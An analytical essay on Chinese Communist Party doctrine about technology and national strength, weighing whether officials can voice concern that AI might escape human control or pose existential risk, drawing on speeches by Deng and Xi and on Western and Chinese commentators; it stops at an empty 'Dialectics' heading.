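# Chinese Communist Party Doctrine on Technological Progress and the Risk of Losing Control of AI

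## What Party doctrine says about technology and national strength

The Chinese Communist Party, which has governed China since 1949, gives technology a central place in its account of history. It follows Karl Marx in teaching that improvements in the means of production drive social change. It also teaches that China suffered a century of invasion and poverty because it had fallen behind the industrial powers. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, draws on both teachings to argue that China must lead in advanced technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), to recover its standing in the world.

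Some researchers in China and elsewhere warn that humans could lose control of advanced AI. The terms they use come from outside Party doctrine. *Loss of control* (失控, *shikong*) means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. *Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. Loss of control need not be existential. For example, a trading program might escape its operators' control for an hour and ruin one bank. Observers disagree about whether the Party can officially voice the fear of existential risk, given what it teaches about technology. The answer depends on what the doctrine contains and which texts state it.

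### Historical materialism

Marx stated the theory most compactly in 1859, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He wrote that people who produce together enter into relations they do not choose. Some own the land and tools, others work for the owners, and custom or law settles who keeps the product. These are the *relations of production*. Their form depends on how developed the *productive forces* are, meaning the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses in production. Law, politics and, ultimately, people's ideas rest on this economic structure.

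Marx argued that as productive forces grow, the property arrangements that once helped them grow begin to hold them back and become "fetters". An era of social revolution follows, and it ends when a new economic structure lets growth resume. The standard example is the end of feudalism. Factories needed workers who could move and sell their labour, but feudal obligations tied peasants to the land.

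Marx added that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that mankind "inevitably sets itself only such tasks as it is able to solve". He was writing about how one social order replaces another. He did not say that every danger of a new technology comes with a remedy, though someone who took his remark as a general law might expect that.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen later restated the theory as separate claims, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx. His *development thesis* is that productive forces tend to become more powerful over time. His *primacy thesis* is that their level of development explains a society's economic structure, which in turn explains its political and legal institutions. This seems circular, because Marx also wrote that capitalists constantly revolutionise their machinery, which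 makes the economic structure the cause of the productive forces' growth. Cohen answered that capitalism exists, where it does, *because* it develops the productive forces, and would give way if it stopped. Biologists likewise explain a bird's hollow bones by their function.

Jon Elster objected that Cohen had no mechanism for history equivalent to natural selection in biology. If societies find better arrangements by trial and error, chance plays a part, and the theory can no longer predict communism. The encyclopedia entry also calls the historical support for the theory patchy at best, since economies have stagnated for long periods without any revolution, sometimes because a ruling class cared more about keeping power than about producing more.

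In the Party's account, China's productive forces failed to grow before 1949. The Party's version of historical materialism is therefore less fatalistic than the textbook one. It holds that productive forces should grow, but that a disciplined party has to make sure they do. Marxism itself does not require growth regardless of the consequences. Some scholars now argue that Marx stopped seeing the earth as merely a means to human ends and, in old age, favoured communism without growth. The Party, however, adopted the ideas he set out in 1859.

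### Deng Xiaoping's formula

During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, radicals persecuted scientists as politically suspect. Deng Xiaoping, who was about to become China's dominant leader, used Marx to undo this in his March 1978 *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*. He argued that Marx had counted science among the productive forces, and that this was truer than ever because semiconductors, lasers and atomic energy had all come out of laboratories. He concluded that people who do scientific work are productive workers and, in a socialist country, belong to the working class. On this basis, scientists were to have at least five-sixths of their working time free for science, with political study and meetings confined to the rest.

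In *Experts: Xi's Science and Technology Speech Echoes and Updates Deng Xiaoping*, Coplin reads Deng's speech as an attempt to win back scientists and break with the trauma of the Cultural Revolution while staying true to Marxism. Deng also warned that without modernisation there could be no sure guarantee of the country's security, and that in the newest industries, falling even three to five years behind left a large gap.

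In 1978 Deng claimed only that science and technology are *part of* the productive forces, and he summarized that speech in the same terms in *The Reform of the System For Managing Science and Technology* (1985). The stronger and more famous wording dates from September 1988, when Deng told Gustáv Husák, the president of Czechoslovakia, that Marx's statement was right but incomplete. Deng called science and technology "a primary productive force" (第一生产力, literally the *first* productive force) in *Science and Technology Constitute A Primary Productive Force* (1988). He cited Japan as evidence, saying that the technological gap between the two countries was small in the 1950s, but that China then closed its doors for twenty years while Japan became an economic power. He warned that wasting another twenty years would have consequences "dreadful to contemplate".

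Deng used the 1978 formula to count scientists among the people again, and the 1988 formula to argue for money, higher salaries and open borders. Together the two formulas moved the Party's attention from class struggle to output. Scholars call the resulting outlook *developmentalism*, the belief that economic and technological growth is the state's first duty and that its other goals depend on it.

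### New quality productive forces

Xi has added his own term, "new quality productive forces", alongside Deng's. Trivium China's *Xi's big idea* (2024) dates its first use to September 2023, during a tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. According to Qiushi's *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024), the term reached the Central Economic Work Conference, where leaders set the next year's economic priorities, in late 2023. On 31 January 2024 it reached the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership of about two dozen people.

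At the Politburo session, Xi explained why he coined the phrase "new quality productive forces", and his argument is nearly the same as Marx's in 1859. Xi said in *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces* (2024) that productive forces are "the final cause of all social and political changes". The new kind are led by innovation and come from breakthroughs in technology, better ways of allocating labour, capital and data, and the upgrading of industry. One measure of success he named is a large rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He also complained that China still depends on others for core technologies in key fields.

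Xi also repeated the other half of the theory, that relations of production must keep up with productive forces. This is awkward for a ruling party, because if new technology sooner or later breaks the political order built on old technology, a government that races to develop AI is helping to bring about its own replacement. India's World's *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History* describes how Party theorists avoid this conclusion. Some argue that the Party guides historical forces and so stands above them. Others argue that the Chinese system has already adapted better than liberal democracies have. Still others define "relations of production" narrowly as arrangements inside firms, which the Party is already reforming.

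Xi's speech comes closest to the last of these. His "new type of relations of production" consists of reforms to markets, the research system and the way money, talent and data reach those who can use them, and leaves out political power. So the Party has kept Marx's claim that technology moves history forward, but dropped the expectation that it will remove the rulers from power. The doctrine's recognised answer to disruptive technology is that institutions should change to suit it. It is unclear whether that answer covers a technology that might itself act against its users. Deng called people the most active of the productive forces, and Xi's list puts labourers first, followed by the means of labour and the things they work on, so both men were describing tools under human control.

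### National rejuvenation and the fear of falling behind

Historical materialism applies to every country, but the urgency in Chinese policy comes from a national story that begins with the Opium War of 1840. Britain defeated the Qing empire in that war and forced it to open its ports. The Party calls its goal *national rejuvenation*, which means restoring the strength and standing that China lost over the following century.

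Xi made the phrase a personal theme within weeks of taking office. On 29 November 2012 the new leadership toured a Beijing exhibition called "The Road to Rejuvenation", where Xi gave the speech *National Rejuvenation* (English text 2024). He told Party members to remember that "backwardness left us vulnerable to attack, whereas only development makes us strong". The first half translates a proverb that Chinese schoolchildren know, 落后就要挨打 ("the backward get beaten"). Xi also attached dates to the goal. China was to be moderately prosperous by 2021, the Party's centenary, and a strong modern socialist country by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In 2017 the Party added 2035 as a halfway mark.

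In a speech to the Central Committee on 29 October 2020, Xi said that foreign invasion and corrupt feudal rule had caused China to miss "the opportunity for an industrial revolution" (*A Great Advance Towards National Rejuvenation*, English text 2023). He presented the Party's whole record as an effort to catch up, from the premier Zhou Enlai's plans for modern industry in 1954 and 1964 through Deng's three-step programme to the present. He also recalled Mao Zedong's 1956 warning that China would deserve to be "scoured from the earth" if it did not catch up within decades.

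Mao's warning matters for any comparison with the literature on existential risk because the Party has long held that a people might perish from having too little technology.

Party doctrine treats technological revolutions as opportunities that last only a limited time, so it takes the lesson of the past as a reason to act now. In May 2018, Xi told China's leading scientists that a new technological revolution was coinciding with a change in China's own economy. The country might grasp the chance, he said, "but we can also miss it" (collected in Ma's *Xi's remarks on the key role of science and technology*, 2019). In an earlier address, published by China Daily as *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (2021), Xi pointed to countries that had modernised by making good use of such a revolution. The research institute MERICS, in *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is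 staying the course on its innovation drive*, reads the 2018 speech as saying that China must become a main world centre of science and control key technologies itself to achieve prosperity and rejuvenation.

AI now has the role that steam and electricity had in the older story. On 8 July 2026 Xi again addressed the country's scientists, in a speech that Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* prints in Chinese and English. He described AI's rise, said the situation "both inspires and presses upon us", and called for China to seize a historic opportunity and become a science and technology power by 2035. Research spending has risen in line with this doctrine, growing by an average of 10% a year over the five-year plan that ended in 2025. That year it reached 2.8% of national output, above the average for the OECD group of mostly rich countries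 for the first time.

### How far the ideology guides policy

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who has studied Xi's writings, argues that Xi believes the ideology in his speeches. The speeches would be weak evidence if he didn't. In *The World According to Xi Jinping*, published in Foreign Affairs, Rudd calls Xi's outlook "Marxist nationalism" and argues that under Xi, ideology drives policy more often than the reverse. Xi has published far more on theory than any Chinese leader since Mao, whereas Deng told a Party conference in 1981 to dispense with theory. Rudd thinks Xi is convinced that history is irreversibly on China's side.

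Rudd's main evidence is that changes in doctrine came before changes in foreign and economic policy and signaled them. That pattern fits a leader who sincerely believes the doctrine, but it fits equally well a leader who decides on practical grounds and then has the doctrine adjusted before acting. Deng's use of Marx to raise professors' salaries shows that a Chinese leader can be impatient with theory and still need it to justify policy. At the least, officials must justify what they want in the approved terms, which limits what they can comfortably say.

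In an essay for the British foundation Nesta, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese governance at Leiden University, argues that Party ideology is the best frame for understanding how China's leaders mean to steer AI. Marxism attracted Chinese reformers as a *scientific* theory of progress, and the Party's authority rests on its claim to apply that theory correctly. This leads to a belief that society, like nature, obeys objective laws (规律, *guilü*), and that those who know the laws can engineer society. After Mao's death, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen gave the belief a technical form, using systems theory as a means to predict and control social order. On this view, AI and big data finally supply the computing power this requires.

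Creemers sees a tension within the same ideology. A state that wants self-correcting systems of government will be drawn to software that makes decisions by itself, but Creemers writes in Nesta that such software threatens the monopoly on political decisions that the Party has kept since 1949. The tension would be slight in health care, where most people agree on the aim, and greater in the courts. This worry about machines and control arises within Party doctrine, independently of Western writing on AI risk, and concerns the Party's hold on power rather than human survival.

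### Coordinating development and security

The Party's teachings on productive forces and national rejuvenation give reasons to speed up technological progress but none to slow it. Since 2014 Xi has built up a second body of teaching, on security, that can supply them. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, gave the official history of this teaching in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*.

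On 15 April 2014 Xi proposed the *comprehensive national security concept* (总体国家安全观) at the first meeting of a new Central National Security Commission. The concept extends national security beyond defence and espionage to the economy, technology, culture and much else. In October 2017 the Party's nineteenth congress made it part of the Party's basic strategy. Xi's report to that congress also described *coordinating development and security* (统筹发展和安全) as a major principle of government. In October 2020 the Central Committee included this principle in the guiding principles for the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan, and that December Xi set out the security concept to the Politburo under ten headings. A National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025 followed. The Central Committee has since made coordinating development and security one of the principles of the current plan, which runs to 2030.

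In the Party journal *Qiushi* in April 2026, Chen (2026) writes that development and security are two wings of one body and that neither lasts without the other. Deng's best-known slogan of the 1990s was that development is the "hard truth", and Chen quotes Xi's extension of it, that security is also a hard truth. Development is the "primary task", and national security is the "number one priority".

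The formula includes no rule for trading off one first priority against the other, and an official can cite it to speed a project up or to slow it down. Chen's 2024 article does rank kinds of security, placing political security, meaning the safety of the Party's rule and of the socialist system, above the rest. Chen also treats security as a means of ensuring that nothing delays or interrupts national rejuvenation.

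The concept is paired with a method called *bottom-line thinking* (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst case while working for the best. Chen asks officials to estimate difficulties more fully and think about risks more deeply. The 2024 Chinese text also includes the phrase 极限思维 (thinking about extremes) and a call to prepare for dangerous storms, both of which the English translation omits. Most of the dangers Chen lists come from human enemies (subversion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockade), though nothing in the method limits it to them. The 2026 article discusses AI mainly as a field of struggle between great powers and as a weapon in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

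Xi discusses technological strength and security in the same speeches. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates the official report of a meeting on 30 January 2026 about "future industries". Xi spoke first of seizing the high ground in science and of national rejuvenation, then of research, companies, taxes and talent, and last of the need to balance development and security. He said regulators should keep the new industries lively while governing them well. His July 2026 speech follows the same order, with ethics and security as the last of six points. In that speech, he called AI and other frontier technologies a "double-edged sword".

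### Two senses of *anquan*

Translators render *anquan* (安全) as "security" in all these formulas, but the word covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. The meaning is usually clear from context. For example, 食品安全 is food safety, meaning freedom from contamination, while 粮食安全 is food security, meaning that the country has enough grain. With AI, the meaning is often unclear even in context. 人工智能安全 can mean that a system will not behave in harmful ways, that hackers cannot break into it, that it will not produce forbidden political content, or several of these at once.

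In the last point of his July 2026 speech, Xi used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The translation in Tracking People's Daily renders it as "security" in "security governance", "security risks" and "high-level security", but as "safe" in the hope that technology will "remain safe and controllable". Other choices would have been defensible, so counts of "AI safety" in English translations partly reflect translators' habits.

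*Controllable* (可控) is also ambiguous. In "safe and controllable" it may mean that humans can control a machine. But when Xi called for a "self-developed, controllable, secure, and reliable" industrial system in his January 2024 speech, the concern was that a foreign government might cut off supplies of chips or machine tools. The best evidence of what an official means is the harm described in the passage or, if none is described, the proposed remedy. For example, a passage that proposes making chips domestically is probably about export controls, while one that proposes a shutdown switch is probably about human control of AI.

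### Weighing an official text

Chinese institutions publish a great deal about AI, but a professor in Beijing does not write with the authority of the Central Committee. Specialists on Chinese politics rank texts by authority roughly in the order below. The ranking is a working convention, and the boundaries between categories are less clear than they look in a table.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | How much weight it has |
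|---|---|---|
| Congress report or Central Committee decision | The Party congress, every five years; the Central Committee, usually once a year | Sets the line for the whole Party, which plans and laws then follow |
| Speech by the general secretary | Xi | Interprets the line, and often contains the next new phrase |
| Article in *Qiushi* or People's Daily | The Central Committee's theory journal and newspaper | Explains the line to officials; the author's post matters a good deal |
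| Ministry rule | A ministry or regulator, often several jointly | Binds companies and agencies in one field |
| Technical standard | A standards committee | Gives engineers a way to comply; many standards are voluntary |
| Expert comment | Scholars, advisers, company scientists | The speaker's own view, unless a higher text takes it up |

The Central Committee has about two hundred full members and settles the wording of its decisions over months, so their phrasing is deliberate. Xi's speeches vary more. Some are published at once, while others circulate inside the Party first, and the timing of their publication is then informative too. *Qiushi* printed his 2018 address to scientists only in March 2021. The translators' introduction to *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science and High Ground for Innovation* (2021) interprets this as a sign that the strategy internal audiences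 had been hearing for three years still stood. The People's Publishing House had the July 2026 speech on sale as a booklet within a week, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). The Party treats texts this way when it expects officials to study them.

Experts can brief Party leaders without their views carrying the leaders' authority. Yu Xiaohui, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, lectured the Politburo at its January 2026 session and made recommendations. The official report, which CSIS translated, mentions the lecture in one sentence and doesn't describe its content. Almost all the rest covers Xi's remarks. Such a session shows that the leaders think a subject is important, but not how much of the expert's advice they accepted.

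A document's political rank does not determine its legal force. A Central Committee decision outranks every ministry, but a company cannot be fined for breaching one. A rule from the internet regulator appears far down the table but can force a product off the market. The upper rows matter most for understanding what the Party is willing to say about AI, and the lower rows for understanding what developers have to do.

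Even commitments made at the highest level of the Party are not always carried out. In late 2013, the Central Committee resolved to give the market "the decisive role" in allocating resources. Rudd recounts in Foreign Affairs that the reforms had stalled by 2015, and the state went on to put trillions of dollars into its own enterprises. The same committee later wrote the need to coordinate development and security into two successive five-year plans.

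## The view that the doctrine leaves no place for existential concern

Some of what observers write about the Party's faith in technology suggests that its officials could never say that AI might wipe out humanity. The full argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. Technology drives history. New productive forces have carried humanity from one stage of society to the next, and AI is the newest of them.
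2. The danger the Party remembers is backwardness. China suffered because it had too little technology, never because it had too much.
3. A machine is a tool. It has no aims of its own and serves whoever controls it.
4. When technology does harm, a bad social system is to blame. Capitalists use machines for profit and imperialists use them for conquest, while the Party's system puts such faults right.
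5. The Party claims the right to rule because it has mastered the laws of development. It therefore cannot admit that there is a technology nobody can master.

It would follow that Chinese officials can discuss people misusing AI, or AI disturbing social order, but not AI causing human extinction.

No single author defends the whole argument. Tanner Greer and Nancy Yu provide evidence for the first two premises, and Nicholas Bequelin and Marlene Laruelle for the other three. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley also argue that China underrates the dangers of AI, but they reason mainly from how Chinese officials handle accidents.

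### Claims about ideology

In *Xi Jinping’s Plan to Save China Through Science* (Greer, 2024), published in Foreign Policy in April 2024, Greer and Yu explain why China's leaders answered a property slump and weak consumer spending with science policy. The premier's work report that March had placed new quality productive forces and science education ahead of "expanding domestic demand", the top goal of the year before. Greer and Yu trace this choice to a story about history that combines Marx, Chinese explanations of the country's defeats, propaganda about its recovery and Western books on great powers. In this story, new technology occasionally overturns the world's economic order, and the country that leads the change becomes dominant, as Britain and then the United States did. Xi told scientists in 2016 that China had missed such revolutions "time and again".

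Greer also shows how much the story omits. When analysts at a think tank under the Ministry of State Security wrote a chapter on the general laws by which great powers rise, they attributed that rise almost entirely to technology and productivity and said next to nothing about military strategy, debt or corruption. The Soviet bloc also bet its economies on new technology and failed, but Party propagandists blame the Soviet collapse on corruption, liberal ideas and foreign subversion. The official history therefore offers many examples of countries adopting a technology too late and hardly any of countries trusting one too much.

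Greer has since put the point more strongly, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *China will be the greatest scientific power the world has ever seen* (2026) that describes the whole party and state as working towards leadership of the next technological revolution. But neither text argues that this stops officials from talking about extinction. In 2024 Greer wrote that China's leaders mentioned AI only as one item in a long list, with quantum computing, plant breeding and new materials, and gave it no special rank. They may have said little about AI's extreme risks because they weren't thinking much about AI in particular.

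Bequelin, a senior fellow at Yale Law School who used to work for Amnesty International, comes closest to concluding that the doctrine leaves no place for existential concern. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, he writes that in Chinese political thinking AI is "not an uncontrollable force but an instrument", and that the Party is responsible for what AI does. A party that claims to lead everything cannot blame the market or the pace of technology for bad results, as Western governments and companies can.

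Bequelin finds the same confidence in technology well before the Communists. Kang Youwei, a reformer in the last years of the Qing empire, argued that Europe's strength came from its material power, not its philosophy. If Bequelin is right, part of what looks like Marxism is an older nationalism. He also notes that the Chinese word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work", which makes AI sound like one more product of human labour. This is weak evidence, because the English word has a similar origin in the Latin for craftsmanship. Bequelin fears that powerful states will use AI for surveillance, and he does not discuss extinction.

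Laruelle, who studies illiberal politics, writes in *China's Civilizational AI Project* that the Party does away with apparent contradictions, such as the one between technology and nature, by declaring that it can govern them. Xi's slogan that "lucid waters and lush mountains are invaluable assets" implies that growth and a clean environment are compatible under correct government. The Party blames the West's failures on democracy, which it says spreads authority so widely that no one is ultimately responsible. By the same reasoning, losing control of AI would be a symptom of bad government and so a problem for other countries, though Laruelle does not draw this conclusion.

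### Claims about habits of governance

Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They set aside the fear of superintelligence at the start and worry instead about accidents such as trading systems that crash a market or a cyberattack that spreads beyond its target. They wrote the article for Foreign Affairs while at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

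Drexel and Kelley's main evidence is what they call "disaster amnesia". Censors suppress news of accidents, so the public cannot demand reform and officials are not forced to learn from them. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the wreckage was buried. In the 1990s, local officials hid the spread of HIV through blood sales, and many were later promoted. Drexel and Kelley think this helps explain why nearly four in five Chinese respondents to a 2022 Ipsos survey believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. They add that a country trying to overtake a rival usually takes more risks than the rival does.

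In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that relatively few people in China were warning about AI and that whistleblowers there had essentially no protection. She asked whether Beijing's support for international standards was "all for show".

Local officials who fear for their jobs will hide bad news under any ideology, not just Marxism, and Drexel and Kelley themselves generalise about authoritarian states. They also mention a simpler explanation for the optimism in the survey, which is that technology came to China together with an escape from poverty. Warnings have become less scarce since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI discuss safety.

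Ideology and habit would also lead officials to avoid different subjects. If ideology is the obstacle, we would expect officials to be able to discuss AI accidents frankly, since better management can prevent them, and to avoid only the subject of extinction. If the obstacle is a habit of hiding bad news, we would expect them to conceal accidents at home but have little trouble warning of a distant catastrophe for which nobody is yet to blame.

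### "Failure to develop is the biggest insecurity"

Premier Li Qiang was defending trade, not discussing AI, when he said 不发展是最大的不安全 ("failure to develop is the biggest insecurity"), a slogan that seems to sum up the view that the doctrine leaves no place for existential concern. He was speaking in Berlin on 19 June 2023 to executives from Siemens, Volkswagen, BASF and other German companies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Li Qiang Has Discussions and Exchanges with Representatives of German Business Community* (2023) records that the conversation covered "de-risking", the proposal that European countries should depend less on China. Li made a similar point about trade in February 2026, when he told the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, that development was the only way for both countries to ensure security, as reported in Xinhua's *China-Germany cooperation the only optimal solution to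 address risks* (2026).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法* ("The AI Law"), debated what a general Chinese law on AI should contain. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, applied the slogan to AI. Quoting Li's words, Zhang argued that the law should lighten developers' duties and excuse them from some liability, because China was still catching up. But Zhang also called for emergency plans against risks that nobody can foresee, and proposed heavier duties for "critical AI", which includes foundation models (large models on which other products run) above a certain level of capability. Zhang evidently saw no conflict between the slogan and preparing for unforeseeable risks.

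Chinese experts also use the slogan when they argue with one another. Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a conference that for a large developing country "development is the greatest security". The speech was published in Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. This warning implies that he thought others were giving security too much weight.

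Li ranked dangers but did not deny that development can create some of its own. Taken literally, as a claim about every possible danger, his remark to German industrialists would mean that slow growth is worse than the end of humanity, which is a good reason not to take it so literally.

### Which steps follow from doctrine

The idea that technology drives history comes directly from Marx, but he did not think technology was harmless, since he expected its growth to destroy ruling classes. The idea rules out extinction only if one also assumes that progress cannot destroy the people who produce it. Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only tasks it can solve does not support this assumption, because it was about changes of social order.

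The memory of backwardness is just as well documented, but the Party also remembers threats to its rule. Bequelin describes how the Soviet collapse and the Party's own near-collapse in 1989 taught its leaders to look for threats early. Chen, the minister of state security, calls vigilance in times of stability a major principle of the Party's governance. A party this anxious about losing power has an obvious reason to fear a machine that might take power from it. The premise therefore supports this view only if leaders see AI solely as a technology China might lack, not also as a possible threat to their rule.

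The idea of the machine as a tool fits the way Marx, Deng and Xi all describe production, although Marxist theorists disagree about whether it holds for AI. The Party's own press has begun to treat AI as different from earlier tools. In *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上* ("When Technology Challenges Ethics, How Can Governance Keep Up?"), published in the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang (2026) wrote that civilisation advances as technology lightens human work, from the abacus to the search engine, but that generative AI is the first tool that tries to replace creation and critical thought. The article is about students who let software think for them, which is far from the problem of a machine with its own aims.

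Marxists have long blamed harm on the social system. The Party added the promise that its own system will correct the harm, which assumes that someone will survive every disaster to make the correction. A government can tighten food inspections after a poisoning, but human extinction would leave nobody to make reforms.

Bottom-line thinking already leads Party writers to consider disasters that would be hard to repair. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), uses it to plan for a "Chernobyl accident" in AI. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, criticises earlier research for neglecting the future effects of AI risks. The article proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, backup systems and measures to stop harm from passing to later generations. Chernobyl happened under a ruling communist party,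 so the comparison implies that socialism alone does not prevent technological disasters. A student's article has little political authority, but a major state research grant on national security law supported this one.

The argument relies most on the premise about mastery, which also has the largest gap. The Party could understand how societies develop, as it claims, without being able to foresee what every machine will do. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), issued in October 2023, acknowledges risks that are "hard to foresee" (难以预知). The specific harms it names include disinformation, interference in other countries' politics and terrorism.

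Official media can also use the words "loss of control" without mentioning extinction. Zhang's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Keep a Firm Grip on the Initiative in AI Governance"), a 2025 opinion piece on the website of the state-owned Global Times, lists technology escaping control (技术失控) among the risks of AI. It describes the danger as a threat to economic and social order, national security and the international order. This is the pattern the view predicts, although one opinion piece cannot show that doctrine caused the omission.

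Warnings about extinction are also conditional. The usual claim is that AI could kill everyone *if* people fail to control it. The Party could accept this and add that its own leadership keeps AI under control, or that the danger comes from reckless American companies. Neither statement contradicts the Party's claim to mastery, and both would even make the Party look good. The doctrine does make it difficult to make the much narrower claim that China, under the Party's leadership, might build an AI that the Party cannot control.

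### What would refute the view

A Central Committee document or a speech by Xi would refute this view most clearly if it named human extinction as a possible result of AI itself, and not only of its use by criminals or foreign governments. A similar statement in *Qiushi* by a serving senior official would be almost as strong evidence. If the text also included Chinese systems among the possible causes, even the narrower version of the view would be wrong.

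Expert comment does not meet this standard. *Superintelligence development* (2026), published by China Daily in February 2026, contains an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discusses why safety should be the top priority. The interviewer was a People's Daily commentator, but China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. International declarations are also ambiguous, because they show what Beijing would accept, which may differ from what it would write alone. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction by AI, includes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China signed along with the United States and many other countries.

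Official silence about existential risk would not prove this view right, because officials may avoid the subject for other reasons. A commentary posted by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes "existential risks" as American terminology that draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. An official who agrees has a reason to avoid the phrase that is unrelated to Marxist doctrine. Beijing's rejection of a slowdown in 2026 does not prove the view either, because a government that is behind in a race has reason to refuse a slowdown whatever it thinks about extinction.

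Evidence of editing would be more persuasive, such as an official summary that kept an expert's warnings about fraud but cut the same expert's warnings about extinction. Chinese critics of AI do have some room to speak. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found that a growing number of people in Chinese media, policy and science doubt AI's promised economic benefits and worry about jobs and safety. If censors tolerated these criticisms and removed only discussion of extinction, doctrine would be a much more likely explanation.

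## The view that the doctrine has room for it

Other observers think Chinese officials could warn about catastrophic AI without giving up anything the Party teaches. In its doctrine, the Party praises technology but also tells officials to prepare for disasters, to expect progress to create new problems and to keep machines in the service of people. An official who warns about AI in any of these terms will sound orthodox.

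This view can mean that the doctrine *permits* existential concern, so that a loyal official can express it without contradicting the Party. It can also mean that the doctrine *produces* the concern, so that officials hold it because of what the Party has taught them. Most of the evidence bears on the first claim.

### Concordia AI's case

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, makes the fullest case that China's leaders take these dangers seriously. Its founder, Brian Tse, wrote the 2025 Time op-ed *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* in response to Americans who argue that their country cannot risk being cautious because China is not. Tse cites a Politburo study session that April at which Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. He adds that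 regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years.

Tse also quotes Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven most senior officials in China. Ding told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Tse concludes that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for development, not a constraint on it.

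Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, including work on whether language models seek power. Tse and a colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, appeared on a podcast also titled *The State of AI Safety in China* (Wallach, 2024). Its summary said that China's government and AI community were well aware of the risks and that international coordination was therefore "quite possible".

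This evidence shows that officials pay close attention to AI, but it is less clear which dangers concern them. A regulator may remove a product because it generates forbidden political content, and a national standard may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards, so the number of standards can rise quickly without changing companies' legal duties. The emergency plan is better evidence, because pandemics and cyberattacks can do harm on a national scale.

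### Adding a danger without opposing growth

Ding's remark about brakes puts the principle of coordinating development and security in plainer words. The principle covers both goals, so a speaker can endorse growth and describe a danger in the same sentence. Yao Xu (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, writes that China aims to seize the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against the risks of unchecked development. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, promised that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". In the same speech, which opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

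The principle can be used to argue for brakes on AI, but it is harder to use in favour of a permanent stop. Someone who thinks that no safeguard could ever make a certain kind of AI safe would have to argue that ending that line of research protects development as a whole, because they are not proposing to coordinate its development with security. The argument is reasonable, since human extinction would end all economic development, but it stretches the principle much further than Ding did.

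### Bottom-line thinking

Bottom-line thinking is about the worst case, so someone who uses it to warn about AI does not have to show that catastrophe is probable. Xi has explained the method with a classical maxim, which is quoted by Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times. According to the maxim, rulers should not forget danger in times of safety, ruin in times of survival, or chaos in times of order. The word for ruin, 亡, can refer to a person's death or the fall of a state.

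On 21 January 2019 Xi gave a speech on bottom-line thinking to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. China Daily's *防范化解各领域重大风险，习近平有明确要求* (2019) ("Xi Jinping Has Clear Requirements for Preventing Major Risks in Every Field") summarises his instructions in seven fields. Under science and technology, Xi asked for an early-warning system and for faster work on laws about AI, gene editing, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. He also called the prevention of major risks a political duty of leading officials. An official who raises a danger can therefore claim to be following an instruction, which gives them some protection.

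But most of Xi's remarks on science that day concerned new laboratories and better-organised research, so he may have been thinking mainly of technological weakness. Bottom-line thinking does not specify the worst case, so Chen could apply it mostly to human enemies and Weng to an AI disaster like Chernobyl. Zeng Yi, whose interview China Daily headlined "Better slow than sorry", is concerned with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. At Davos, Ding warned of a "gray rhino", a large danger that people can see but ignore. In the passage MIRI quotes, he was describing the result of reckless competition among countries.

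### Dialectics

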